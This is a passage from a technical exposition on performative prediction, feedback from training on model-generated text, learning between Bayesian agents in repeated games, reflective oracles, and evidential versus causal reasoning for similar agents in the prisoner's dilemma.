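For $\beta=1.5$, any penalty above 0.5 makes the forecasts converge. With $\delta=1$, they settle at 20 hours, but people then watch for 40. A video with half the model-independent appeal settles at 10 hours, so the ranking of the two videos is right although both forecasts are wrong. The ranking can be wrong if promotion affects some videos more than others. For example, a video with $s=10$ and $\beta=0.5$ settles at 6.7 hours, below one with $s=5$ and $\beta=1.5$, which settles at 10.

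Hardt also shows how to use three successive forecasts to measure the feedback. Without a penalty, the second change in the forecast divided by the first is $\beta$. In the diverging example this is $(47.5-25)/(25-10)=1.5$. Other changes between rounds, such as drift in the audience's tastes, could distort the result.

The same analysis applies to language models that train partly on text from earlier versions. If each new training set is 90% model text and 10% fresh human text, and training is perfect, the difference between the model's text and human text shrinks by a tenth each round, leaving about 10% of it after 22 rounds. If developers instead keep all the old data and add new data in the same proportions each round, roughly half the difference remains after 1,000 rounds.

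Finding a stable model can be hard for any algorithm when the problem has many parameters. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once the feedback is slightly above the threshold for convergence, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and computer scientists know of no efficient method for finding one. The result holds even for squared error and a response that is a linear function of the model plus a constant.

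Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by choosing at random among several models. They prove that if an algorithm's average ordinary regret goes to zero, an equal mixture of the models it has produced becomes stable, however people respond. In the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, a forecaster can choose between 0.50 and 0.49 with equal probability, so that half the outcomes are zeros and half are ones. The average squared error is then 0.255, and the best fixed forecast would have had an error of 0.25 on the same outcomes.

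This theorem also shows that stability is a weak guarantee. Ordinary regret and stability both judge alternatives on the data that the present behaviour produced, so steady defection against tit-for-tat counts as stable. To find something better, the forecaster has to try other forecasts and observe the response, which also changes the population it is learning about. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, an app's existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

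### When each learner has to model the other

So far the environment has followed some fixed rule, however complicated. If it contains another Bayesian learner, that rule depends on the learner's beliefs about the agent. Mixtures converge only if their class of environments contains the true one, so each learner's class must contain the other learner, which has a class of its own.

Suppose two players repeatedly show a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Each assumes that the other chooses sides independently with some fixed probability, which rules out an opponent who learns. Each predicts the other's next move with Laplace's rule and plays the best reply, so the history determines every move, except perhaps in ties. The players end up playing longer and longer runs of heads and tails. Their shares of heads approach one half, so each player's forecast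 approaches 50/50, with a log loss of about 1 bit per round, although predicting a repeat of the last move would usually be right.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied the case where this problem does not arise. They proved that if every player's beliefs give positive probability to everything that can happen under the true strategies, the forecasts converge to the truth and play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium. A common way to meet this condition is to give each player beliefs that contain a *grain of truth*, meaning positive weight on the other players' actual strategies.

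John Nachbar argued in 1997 that it is hard to ensure that the class of opponents a player considers includes the actual opponent. A player who considers many possible opponents will often have a best reply that is more complex than any of them. For example, the best reply to a mixture of all finite-memory strategies may depend on the entire history, because the weights in the mixture depend on it. If the opponent reasons in the same way and plays such a reply, its strategy is also outside the class. Adding these best replies to the class creates new mixtures, whose best replies may again be outside it. AIXI has the same difficulty. Its class contains all computable environments, but AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not in the class.

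One solution is a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", even about programs that consult the device themselves. It avoids contradictions because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

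In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct a class that contains all computable strategies and also the best responses to mixtures over the class. They showed that agents using Thompson sampling come close to a Nash equilibrium even in unknown games. Cole Wyeth and colleagues published an extended treatment in 2025. The construction proves that mutual prediction is consistent, but it isn't a practical method for building agents, because a program can only approximate a reflective oracle in the limit, not compute it exactly.

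### Agents that predict their own actions

In November 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues built on this work in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents have hypotheses about whole *universes*, each describing both the environment and the agent. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and its actions can be evidence about other agents. For example, an agent's choice to cooperate suggests that another agent running a similar program will cooperate too.

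The clearest example is two identical programs playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent treats its action as an intervention, it holds the other's probability of cooperating fixed at some $p$, and defecting is better by $1+p$ points, as before. If it treats its action as evidence, it expects the other to do the same, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. Cooperating can be better even if the programs are not identical. If the other agent matches the agent's choice with probability $s$, whichever choice it makes, cooperating is worth $3s$ and defecting is worth $5-4s$, so cooperating is better when $s$ exceeds 5/7, about 71%.

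Meulemans and colleagues argue that an accurate predictor should take similarities between agents into account. Agents may be similar because they come from the same base model, for example. Similar agents also get more weight under Solomonoff's prior, because two copies of a 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, whereas two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000. The researchers use reflective oracles to construct a model class that includes the agents themselves, so the agents' forecasts of one another converge.

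They also prove that their agents approach what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best reply given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar it is to the others. Such an equilibrium does not guarantee cooperation, because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong.

The first argument for interventions is that the agent's choice does not cause the other player's move, so the agent gets more by defecting whatever a separate copy is about to do. There is also a practical risk that a predictor will apply a correlation from other people's behaviour to an agent that lacks their knowledge, as in the example of the boxes with the prize and the frog. For the same reason, an agent that has mostly seen pairs of friends cooperate might cooperate with a stranger and get nothing.

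The box example does not refute evidential reasoning in general, because an agent with an accurate model of itself would know that its guess carries no information about the prize, and both methods would give a probability of 1/2. The methods also agree if the agent has already seen the other agent's move, or if the two choices are independent given what the agent knows. Against tit-for-tat, both lead to cooperation when enough rounds remain, because the agent's move causes the reply. The two methods lead to different actions only when the agent's choice remains correlated with something it does not cause, and the correlation is strong enough to change which action looks best.

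A designer can check for such a correlation by using a coin flip to set the agent's move in some rounds. If the other agent's moves match those the agent chooses itself but not those set by the coin, the correlation comes from similar reasoning rather than causal influence. The test cannot settle which method to use for the decision. Someone who favours interventions will say that the coin-flip rounds show the effect of an action, and someone who favours evidence will reply that the agent is not deciding by coin flip. For most predictors, treating actions as inputs remains the safer default, since similarity is hard to establish and wrongly assuming it can be harmful. The question becomes pressing when a developer deploys many copies of one model that must interact.
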